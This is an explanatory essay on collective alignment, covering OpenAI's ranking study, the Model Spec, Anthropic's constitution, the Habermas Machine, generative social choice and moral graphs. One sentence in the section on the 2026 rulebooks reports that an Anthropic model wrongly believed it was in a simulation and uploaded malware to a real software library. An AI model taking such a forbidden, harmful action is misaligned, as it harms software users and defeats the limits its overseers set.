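OpenAI asked people to judge example responses instead of statements. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a chatbot should do. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choice, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

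The participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

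The 80% figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If 80% of people prefer a frank answer to a warm one, and the ranker also puts the frank answer first, agreement is 80% and no single ranking could do better. If everyone prefers the frank answer on all five of a set of prompts, but the ranker puts the warm one first on one of them, agreement is also 80%, but a developer could fix the mismatch by changing the ranker's rules.

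The ranker is also an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI says the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, so a different model might rank the responses differently. The ranker had also already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

### Turning disagreements into rules

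OpenAI tested two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model used the disagreements between people and the ranker, along with people's explanations, to propose new wording. The ranker then ranked the responses again under that wording, and the system kept the proposals that increased agreement. One version examined large batches of conversations and another examined one conversation at a time, but their proposals largely overlapped.

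In the other method, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported the intention behind each proposal, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. This worked better for subtle cases. In one conversation, it led to the conclusion that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read responses from a million people.

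A proposal can pass the automated test even if nobody wants it. Suppose people ranked frank answers to the café user higher because those answers were shorter. A rule favouring frankness would bring the ranker closer to their rankings, and so would a rule favouring brevity. The explanations can help to distinguish the two if people knew and wrote down why they preferred an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that it could only settle whether participants supported a proposed change by going back to them, which it did not do.

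OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It divided them into clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers also considered risks that the rankings could not show, such as the risk that a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation.

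This last consideration reflects a limit of the study that OpenAI acknowledges. Participants judged each conversation in isolation and did not weigh one principle against another. Somebody might rank an erotic story highly without considering how a company would keep it away from children, so it is reasonable to hesitate before turning that ranking into a rule for hundreds of millions of users. But participants ignored the trade-off because OpenAI did not ask them about it, so their silence is not evidence that they would have been careless about it.

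### A person as votes or as rankings

Anthropic's experiment represented a person by her votes on short statements, and OpenAI's by her rankings of concrete answers. On Polis, the café user could agree that an AI should be kind, honest and as helpful as possible, and all of these ideas are in the public constitution. But her votes would not settle whether she should get the warm answer or the frank one, because the warm answer is kinder and the frank one is more honest. Ranking the two answers for OpenAI would settle that case, but not how the AI should respond when a user asks about a divorce.

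| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A person's input | Votes on about 38 short statements | Rankings of four answers for 5 to 20 prompts, with explanations |
| What it loses | How to apply a principle, how much it matters and what to give up for it | The general rule behind a ranking, and effects beyond the conversation |
| Who chose the questions | Participants, after 21 initial statements and heavy moderation | OpenAI |
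| Who turned answers into rules | Researchers | Researchers and reasoning models |
| Who decided what to adopt | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project for the research model, Anthropic for Claude | OpenAI |

Voting on Polis requires less consistency than ranking does. A person can pass on a statement, or she can agree both that the AI should put the common good first and that it should put individual liberty first, and Polis will count both votes. As a result, contradictions that she might have resolved herself end up in the constitution, and the grader has to handle them.

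Both methods assume that people's values are stable, because each collected answers only once. Both also assume that people's answers reveal their values, but they collected different kinds of answers. Anthropic's participants voted on statements, which shows the wording they endorse, while OpenAI's participants ranked finished responses, which shows the text they like. Rankings are closer to what people will experience as users, but the style of a response can influence them more easily. OpenAI improved on this by also collecting written explanations, although reasoning models did much of the reading.

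Both projects gave people the most influence where they already agreed. On questions that divided people, where a decision would have mattered most, the answers came from the companies or their models. In 2023, the statements excluded for lack of agreement between the groups included one that put the common good first and one that put individual liberty first. The team had written both to prompt a range of views. The resulting constitution had no principle on the subject, so the model's position depended on the rest of its training. OpenAI likewise focused on shared preferences and left the study of disagreement to future research.

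### The rulebooks of 2026

Neither company has since given the public control of its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. It also says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024.

The Spec centres on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither users nor developers who build on its models can override them. These rules mostly prohibit things, such as help with making a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. A user can change the tone of a conversation just by how she writes, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. The café user's late-night messages could therefore get her a gentler answer,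 but they shouldn't make ChatGPT hide a problem with the rent.

This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties of aggregating preferences. If one user wants criticism and another wants encouragement, each can have what they want, and nobody has to combine their preferences. The hard rules and the defaults still require collective decisions. OpenAI wanted public input on the defaults because they affect everyone who never changes them.

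Anthropic took a different direction in January 2026, when it published an 84-page constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports on a Harvard panel about it, where the law professor Jonathan Zittrain quoted a passage on how Claude's helpfulness should come from care for "users' overall flourishing". This approach models a person as having interests she may not express, rather than as the sum of her votes. It also drops the authority assumption, so somebody has to judge what flourishing means.

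Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including Zittrain, a California judge and a Vatican official. They could point out problems that a thousand people voting on single sentences would miss, but they were unelected and only advised the company. Zittrain noted that Anthropic has openly said its document isn't a constitution in the legal sense, one "flowing from the governed".

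Publishing the rules also doesn't guarantee that a model follows them, and public control over the rules is worth less if the model follows them only partly. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully match the Spec, partly because training lags behind and can't cover every situation. At the Harvard event, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank conceded the same about Claude. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. According to the Harvard Gazette, this arguably broke one of the constitution's hard constraints.

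### Who should have the last word

Developers have good reasons to keep some discretion. They can see risks across millions of conversations that a participant who reads five or twenty would miss. They also know what training can do, and Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the 2023 models without working closely with the people who had invented the method. A sample of 1,000 Americans has no obvious right to make rules for users in Kenya, and a company that automatically adopted the sample's votes could use them to deflect criticism of bad rules.

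OpenAI adds an argument about who should judge what is good for society. It trains its models to follow the chain of command and doesn't want them to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if models followed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone. So if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should help write it without demanding an ethical justification. This leaves more decisions to users, though OpenAI still sets the limits.

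But the companies have interests of their own. OpenAI promises in the Spec to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but a user who thinks it has broken that promise can't vote the management out. OpenAI also misjudged its own evidence in the April 2025 update, when it gave more weight to favourable clicks than to its testers' unease. A company that chooses the questions, interprets the answers and reviews the results can describe almost any outcome as public input.

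The expertise of OpenAI's staff doesn't answer this objection. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model can't work out the right rules alone, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The same argument applies to its staff. They know more than the public about whether a safeguard works, which is a strong reason to let them set limits on dangerous help. But they have no comparable advantage in deciding how freely a chatbot should discuss sex or politics with adults, which were among the subjects where participants disagreed with the ranker.

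As a partial remedy, OpenAI could show its final proposals to the same participants, along with the risks its reviewers had identified, and ask whether they still agreed. It could then publish its reasons for any proposal it rejected against their wishes. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer attribute a rule to people who had never seen it.

A more radical proposal would let a randomly selected council of citizens choose the constitution. The council could spend weeks on the trade-offs that both projects left out, and its members would not depend on the company for their careers. Random selection also includes people nobody would think to invite. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a 99% chance of at least one seat on a council of 100, but only a 46% chance on a panel of 12.

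One seat doesn't give a group much power, though, and random selection can also misrepresent the majority. If 55% of the population favours one of two constitutions, a council of 100 would still contain a majority for the other about 13% of the time, before its members had discussed anything. Voters couldn't remove the members afterwards. Without a legal right to bind the company, the council could only advise it. Its influence would also depend on who wrote the options. A council could decide whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first only if the drafters gave it constitutions that differed on that point.

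## The Habermas Machine: group statements in place of votes

Whoever drafts the options limits what people can choose in a council or a survey. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tested a system that writes new options from what the participants have said. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

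### From opinions to a group statement

About five people receive a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons. The whole round, including this writing, takes about 15 minutes. It continues as follows:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
2. A reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
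3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these steps to get several finalists.
4. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks one.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The language model uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the first statement and the revised one.

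Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, further trained on data from 2,473 earlier participants. The team fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in RLHF. But this reward model takes a person's opinion as input, so it can predict different rankings for different people.

The procedure models a person as someone who can state and revise her opinions, but a learned predictor votes for her in the first election. This relaxes the stability assumption, because the procedure allows for people changing their minds and collects their views again. It also partly relaxes the revelation assumption. The café user could write that she wants encouragement but needs to know about the rent, which she could not express with a click. The procedure still relies on her paragraph containing enough information to predict how she would rank 16 statements she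 has never seen.

The Habermas Machine still assumes coherence, since its predictor gives everyone a complete and consistent ranking. It also still assumes authority, because the best statement is whichever one the group endorses most, and the system doesn't check facts. It relies less on comparability than RLHF does, because it uses only rankings and gives each member one equal vote. A 2022 predecessor combined predicted scores, which meant weighing one person's strength of feeling against another's.

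### The Schulze method

Suppose Maya, Tom and Priya are discussing the voting age, and the language model has written three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | B | C |
| Tom | B | C | A |
| Priya | C | A and B equally | |

B beats C by two votes to one, and C beats A by two to one. A and B tie, because Maya prefers A, Tom prefers B and Priya doesn't care. The Schulze method breaks the tie by comparing chains of wins. A chain runs from X to Y if each statement in it beats the next, and its strength is the number of votes behind its weakest win. X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

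The chain from B to C to A has a strength of 2. A beats nothing, so there is no chain from A to B, and B finishes ahead of A. B also beats C directly, and there is no chain from C back to B, so B wins.

If Priya preferred A to B, the majorities would form a cycle in which every chain had a strength of 2, so all three statements would tie. In a larger group, the majorities usually differ in size. In the earlier example of a cycle, 65% preferred A to B, 75% preferred B to C and 60% preferred C to A. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 65%, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 60%. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 65%, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 60%. So A wins, although RLHF would favour B.

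The team chose the Schulze method because near-identical candidates don't split the vote. This matters when one language model writes all 16 candidates, since some will differ only in wording. The method also avoids the problem with the Borda rule, under which adding the misspelled copy changed the winner. In that example, A beat every other response by 51 to 49, so the Schulze method would choose A with or without the copy.

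### The experiments of 2023

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's lead is modest, and its main practical advantage is that it produces a statement in seconds rather than minutes.

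In three further sets of groups, 64–68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. People may simply prefer statements they have worked on, so the team ran a control in which everybody wrote critiques but some of the new statements did not use them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

The team also measured whether people's own positions converged. Participants rated fixed claims such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the session. Group agreement, the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average effect amounts to one such switch in every five discussions.

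Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement didn't change, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the result. But in an exploratory analysis, positions also converged when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so a good group statement may have this effect whether a person or a machine writes it.

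To measure how much weight minorities got, the team converted the texts into vectors and located each statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29. It rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because minorities had objected to the first version. People's own positions nevertheless shifted towards the majority on balance, with the majority growing in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

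Finally, the team recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions shifted less on three other questions and didn't change on Brexit. Every group used the machine and none heard from experts, so the trial doesn't show whether opinions in an ordinary citizens' assembly would have shifted the same way.

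These results and models are now three years old, but a newer chatbot isn't automatically a better mediator. Even in 2024, the small, specially trained reward model outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger system. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a reassessment by an overlapping team, leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes consultations that used AI tools for the simpler task of sorting public comments by theme, and reports tests of similar tools in the European Citizens' Panels.

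### A slate of statements

A single shared statement poorly represents people who disagree about substance. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, for example, the statements on the common good and on individual liberty were both left out. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people, so a view that 60 people hold should get about three statements.

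The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. The procedure matches each person with one statement on the slate, with 20 people per statement. The slate violates the guarantee if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level, such as "excellent", but all rate their own matches below it. The guarantee is strong in that the other statement can be anything somebody could have written, even if nobody has. But it is also weak, because a group of exactly 20 has no claim under it if even one member rates their own match at or above that level.

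The procedure queries a language model in two ways. A generative query is meant to produce the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the people not yet matched with a statement is as high as possible. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. The procedure adds the generated statement to the slate, matches it with the 20 people predicted to like it most, removes those people and repeats the process with the rest.

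The proof is short if the queries are answered perfectly. Suppose 20 people would all rate a missing statement "excellent", but all were matched to statements they rate lower. At the start of the round that first removed any of the 20, all of them were still present, so the query could have returned the missing statement. The statement it did return must therefore have had at least 20 "excellent" ratings. The procedure then removed the 20 people who liked that statement most, so everyone removed in that round rates their match "excellent". At least one of them belongs to the original 20, which contradicts the assumption.

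Real queries fall short of this, because no model can search every possible statement or read an unlimited number of opinions. Fish and colleagues proved that if each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the population. That worst case requires strange preferences, in which almost any set of people shares a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If preferences have more structure, queries about random samples are enough, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

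For a later version of the paper, the team ran a pilot on abortion in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents answered questions at length, and GPT-4o helped turn their answers into five statements. Three were pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the team matched 20 of them to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

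The figure was 78 when the team gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements. The elaborate procedure therefore added six people, in one trial on an issue whose main positions are well known. To test the guarantee, the team looked for groups that would prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members when they tested the new slate and nine when they tested the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed to violate the guarantee. A statement on neither slate might have attracted a larger group.

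The predictions were reasonably accurate. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. But it had far more information about each participant than the Habermas Machine did, because participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and had rated four other statements. Writing good statements is harder than predicting ratings. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), compensates for unreliable generation by considering many statements each time.

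A slate of statements describes a disagreement without settling it. If a developer has five statements about how frank a chatbot should be, someone still has to choose a default or let each user pick.

### Vague wording, slanted mediators and wrong predictions

A system that aims for endorsement can succeed by producing statements too vague for anyone to object to. Maya and Priya might both endorse "We believe that young people's voices matter" and then vote on opposite sides. Outside raters found the machine's statements for groups of five informative, but in 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that statements for much larger groups might be short and bland. But vagueness can't explain the rise in group agreement, because the team measured it on fixed claims that the machine hadn't written. Ratings of those claims are better evidence of common ground than the endorsements are. An organiser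 could also ask everyone who endorses a statement what should happen next, and check whether their answers match.

A deeper objection is that agreement may be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The DeepMind team replies that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process. That is a reasonable aim, but the rating question asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether they endorsed it on those grounds.

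The mediator could also steer the group, since it writes the compromises the group considers. The team tested whether groups that saw more statements leaning to one side moved towards that side, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about crude bias, but the test only covers movement between "agree" and "disagree". It would not detect a mediator that consistently favoured economic reasons over religious ones. Human mediators are biased too, but their biases differ and may partly cancel out across many groups. If the same model mediates every group, even a small slant pushes them all in the same direction.

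Errors in the predicted rankings matter because the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. Suppose Tom writes that 16-year-olds could start with council elections. The reward model treats this as general support for a lower voting age and predicts that he ranks the statements B, A, C. A now beats C by two votes to one, so B no longer has a chain to A, and A and B tie. This error gives A, the statement Tom likes least, the same chance as B. Tom can still vote against A if it becomes a finalist, but only statements that survive the simulated election are available for him to support.

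Such errors may also affect some people more than others, because language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The 2026 reassessment suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them make corrections. This takes time, and a participant who understands the system could manipulate the result through the corrections or by giving a deliberately extreme opinion. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate in people's place, because reading, writing and coming back take up so much of people's attention. That saves effort, but it makes the outcome depend even more on the predictions.

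For a larger group of 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest finding a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. Participants could check the statements at every level. But if each level followed its majority, a view could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The machine gives minorities more weight than majority rule does, so the distortion might be smaller. The team has not yet tested the idea.

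### Letting people talk to each other

Members of a group using the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. This protects shy people and prevents anyone from dominating, and participants said they almost never felt pressure to adopt a view. But it also gives members little chance to build trust. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation".

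AI can also help people who are talking directly to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online chat had an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on policy, whereas the Habermas Machine brought positions closer together. Tolerance may matter more than closer agreement when people have to live under rules they argued against.

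Citizens' assemblies rely on conversation. Their randomly selected members hear from experts and discuss a question before making recommendations, which can be quite specific. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Canada's assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson. A statement of about 100 words, written in 15 minutes without any expert evidence, can't serve the same purpose.

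It isn't clear that assemblies produce better agreement, though. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which assemblies have made opinions more uniform or more polarised, and decisions better or worse. In the DeepMind experiments, the people without a mediator could read one another's opinions but not discuss them, so the results don't show whether the machine does better than a conversation. Deliberation can also be slow. One public process in the United States took 20 years to produce a kidney allocation formula with ten variables, though doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

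In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed combining the two approaches. Chatbots would first consult people around the world and produce a draft set of principles for AI within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft together in online groups with AI facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. She cites Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality as evidence that direct discussion can reach thousands of people. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated there in small online groups.

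A drawback of this order is that the first draft would come from models, whose answers reflect particular values. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that these values are often more extreme than the average survey respondent's and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. Later participants could change the draft, but they would start from its choice of topics. Publishing several competing drafts, as in a slate, would reduce the influence of that choice.

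*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast AI companies should advance. It compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare, but will take the hare if they doubt that the others will wait for the stag. If a share of the stag is worth 3, a hare 2, and waiting for a stag that escapes 0, waiting is the better choice only when the chance that everybody else will wait is above two thirds. The hunters therefore need assurance about each other, not force. Landemore and Tang argue that this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies bring in can't fully reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent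 of both companies and governments.

An assembly can use a group statement to say how much risk people will accept in exchange for faster progress, but it would still need inspectors to detect secret training runs. It would also need leverage over AI companies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a way to give that leverage to a national citizens' council like the one in the previous section. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the constitutions the council chose. A global assembly has no comparable customer to rely on, so it would depend on governments to act on its findings. The speed of an AI mediator hardly matters for getting them to act. If the Chinese government doubts an American company's promises, for example, it is unlikely to accept a group statement written by an American model.

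## Moral graphs: eliciting the reasons behind preferences

The Habermas Machine uses people's reasons to write and revise a group statement and to predict how those people will rank the candidate statements. Some researchers want to go further and have AI systems learn these reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published the philosophical case for this in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024. In April of that year, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had described a method for collecting reasons and combining them in a "moral graph" in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

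### What a ranking leaves out

People construct their preferences from reasons, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a developer who records only the preferences can't tell what people will prefer in new cases. Suppose the café user ranks a frank answer above a warm one. She may want to protect her savings, or she may find warmth from a machine insincere. The developer then writes a third answer that is warm but includes the correct figures for the rent. She will probably like it if she cares about her savings and dislike it if she objects to the warmth, so the developer can't predict her reaction from her original ranking alone.

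They next consider incommensurable values, which have no common scale. They give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If the café user were indifferent between her job and the café, a pay rise of €20 a month would make her keep the job. If she is still torn after the rise, she was not indifferent. No utility function can represent this. Since she preferred neither option before the rise, it would have to set u(job) = u(café), but then u(job with the rise) would be higher than u(café), which would mean she now prefers the job.

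Defenders of expected utility theory reply that a rational person would not have such gaps. The theory requires her to assign a number to every outcome and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Otherwise, they argue, a dealer could exploit her. She starts with the job with the rise and swaps it for the café, since she prefers neither. She then swaps the café for the job without the rise, for the same reason. After two trades she was willing to make, she has lost €20 a month.

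Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory: never accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. She has turned down the job with the rise, so she also refuses the job without it and keeps the café. She loses nothing and never has to rank the café against the job. The drawback is that her choices depend on her history, since someone never offered the rise could reasonably take the job without it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends complete preferences, relies on principles that exclude this dependence. The dependence seems a small drawback, and less strange than requiring her to have a preference she can't find.

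### The reply from richer utility functions

If an outcome includes a person's whole history and her reasons, some utility function will fit whatever she does. A defender of utility functions can therefore say that the café examples describe outcomes too crudely. But this fit proves little, because the function can simply award a point for whatever she did, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, and that doesn't predict what she will do next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function.

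To make predictions, the modeller has to restrict the function, for instance by making a shopper's utility depend only on price, taste and health. Choosing those features requires a theory of the shopper's reasons, which her preferences alone don't provide. A function that fits behaviour can also misrepresent the person. If the café user tosses a coin and opens the café, the function may record a preference for cafés, and an assistant that maximises it would steer her towards another café.

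The reply does succeed against a stronger claim, that mathematics can't represent thick values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formal tools that allow for gaps, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. In an undated working draft, Edelman and Zhi Xuan also accept that researchers could add norms and values to existing utility functions instead of building new theories. The critique therefore applies to using one number per outcome as the target for an AI system in every situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single score reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or checking homework, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

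### Norms that fit a role

If preferences are only evidence of what matters to people, a developer needs a different target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the norms that fit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general chatbot should behave like a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already works roughly this way, because developers often ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy.

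A good assistant, in their account, admits when it is unsure what a person wants or which option is best in a hard choice. It respects the person's values, even where they conflict with her immediate request, and avoids harming others. For the café user, this means explaining the rent and letting her choose between the café and the job. But it is unclear what the assistant should do if she says she doesn't want to hear about the rent, because respecting her autonomy then conflicts with respecting her deeper values. The norms also depend on the role the developer chooses, since a company could call its companion chatbot an assistant, a friend or entertainment.

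Many people use the same system, so somebody has to decide on its norms. The usual theoretical argument for adding up preferences instead is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that they share the same beliefs about probabilities, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

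U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it doesn't apply if people have gaps in their preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have affected people negotiate standards that each can accept. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their wishes favours building it, while a negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto. Where people can't agree, they suggest separate systems if nobody else gets hurt, or norms that people would hypothetically accept. Somebody then has to model what people would accept, which brings back the problem of inference. Still, people can probably agree more easily on a few limits than on a ranking of all outcomes. European legislators, for example, agreed on a list of banned practices.

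### From an interview to a values card

Moral graph elicitation is one way to find such standards. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. For someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, attending to whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking whether it is open is only a practical matter.

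In the study, GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question. If the participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a values card with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The "Igniting Curiosity" card, for example, listed signs of genuine interest and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes. If a very similar card already existed, they saw that one and said how well it represented them.

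GPT-4 next looked for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote a short story for each pair about someone who moved from the old value to the new one. Participants said whether that person had become wiser in the given context. The person counted as wiser if the new value made the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it against other concerns. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one.

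On parenting, participants accepted a move from discipline to curiosity because both aim at a sense of achievement. They did not accept a move between curiosity and a healthy family environment, because that would mean caring about something different.

### A graph with four values

Klingefjord and colleagues selected values using PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It measures how much time a random walker spends at each value. The walker usually follows an arrow to a wiser value, but 15% of the time, in the customary setting, it jumps to a random value. It always jumps from a value with no outgoing arrow.

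Suppose participants discuss how to advise someone with a risky plan, like the café user. They produce four values and three arrows: from enthusiasm to honest encouragement, from frankness to honest encouragement, and from honest encouragement to informed choice. Let b be the score that every value gets from random jumps. Enthusiasm and frankness score b each. Honest encouragement scores b + 0.85 × 2b = 2.7b, and informed choice scores b + 0.85 × 2.7b = 3.295b. The scores must add to 1, so b is about 0.125.

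| Value | Incoming arrows | Score | Score after adding an arrow from informed choice to enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | 0 | 0.125 | 0.310 |
| Frankness | 0 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Honest encouragement | 2 | 0.338 | 0.333 |
| Informed choice | 1 | 0.412 | 0.320 |

Honest encouragement has more incoming arrows, but informed choice wins because participants judged it wiser than a value that already had a high score. This scoring is meant to find values that few people think of but many recognise as better.

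The last column shows the effect of a cycle. Suppose a majority also decides that someone who stops gathering information and shares the user's excitement has become wiser. Three of the values now form a cycle, and honest encouragement narrowly ranks first. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in their data and ignored its arrows. Doing the same here would leave only the arrow from frankness to honest encouragement, so honest encouragement would still rank first. The extra majority judgement therefore changes the result whether the cycle's arrows are kept or ignored. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve cycles, and suggest separate models for different users or a vote.

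The method relies on fewer of the five assumptions than RLHF does. It doesn't infer values from clicks, it treats some changes of mind as learning, and it counts judgements without comparing how strongly people feel. It gives authority to what most participants consider wiser rather than to what they want. It still partly assumes coherence, because PageRank scores two values even when participants leave them unranked. A developer who trains on the highest-scoring value therefore puts incommensurable values back on a single scale.

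### Five hundred Americans in 2024

The trial involved 500 people, recruited online to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions to discuss: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

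| Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Arrived at a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The 89% fairness figure measures whether participants approved of their own value's position in the graph, not whether they approved of the values that won. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value with one neighbour that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. Their abstract reports this as 89% considering the whole graph fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* later reported that 89% found both the process and the output fair.

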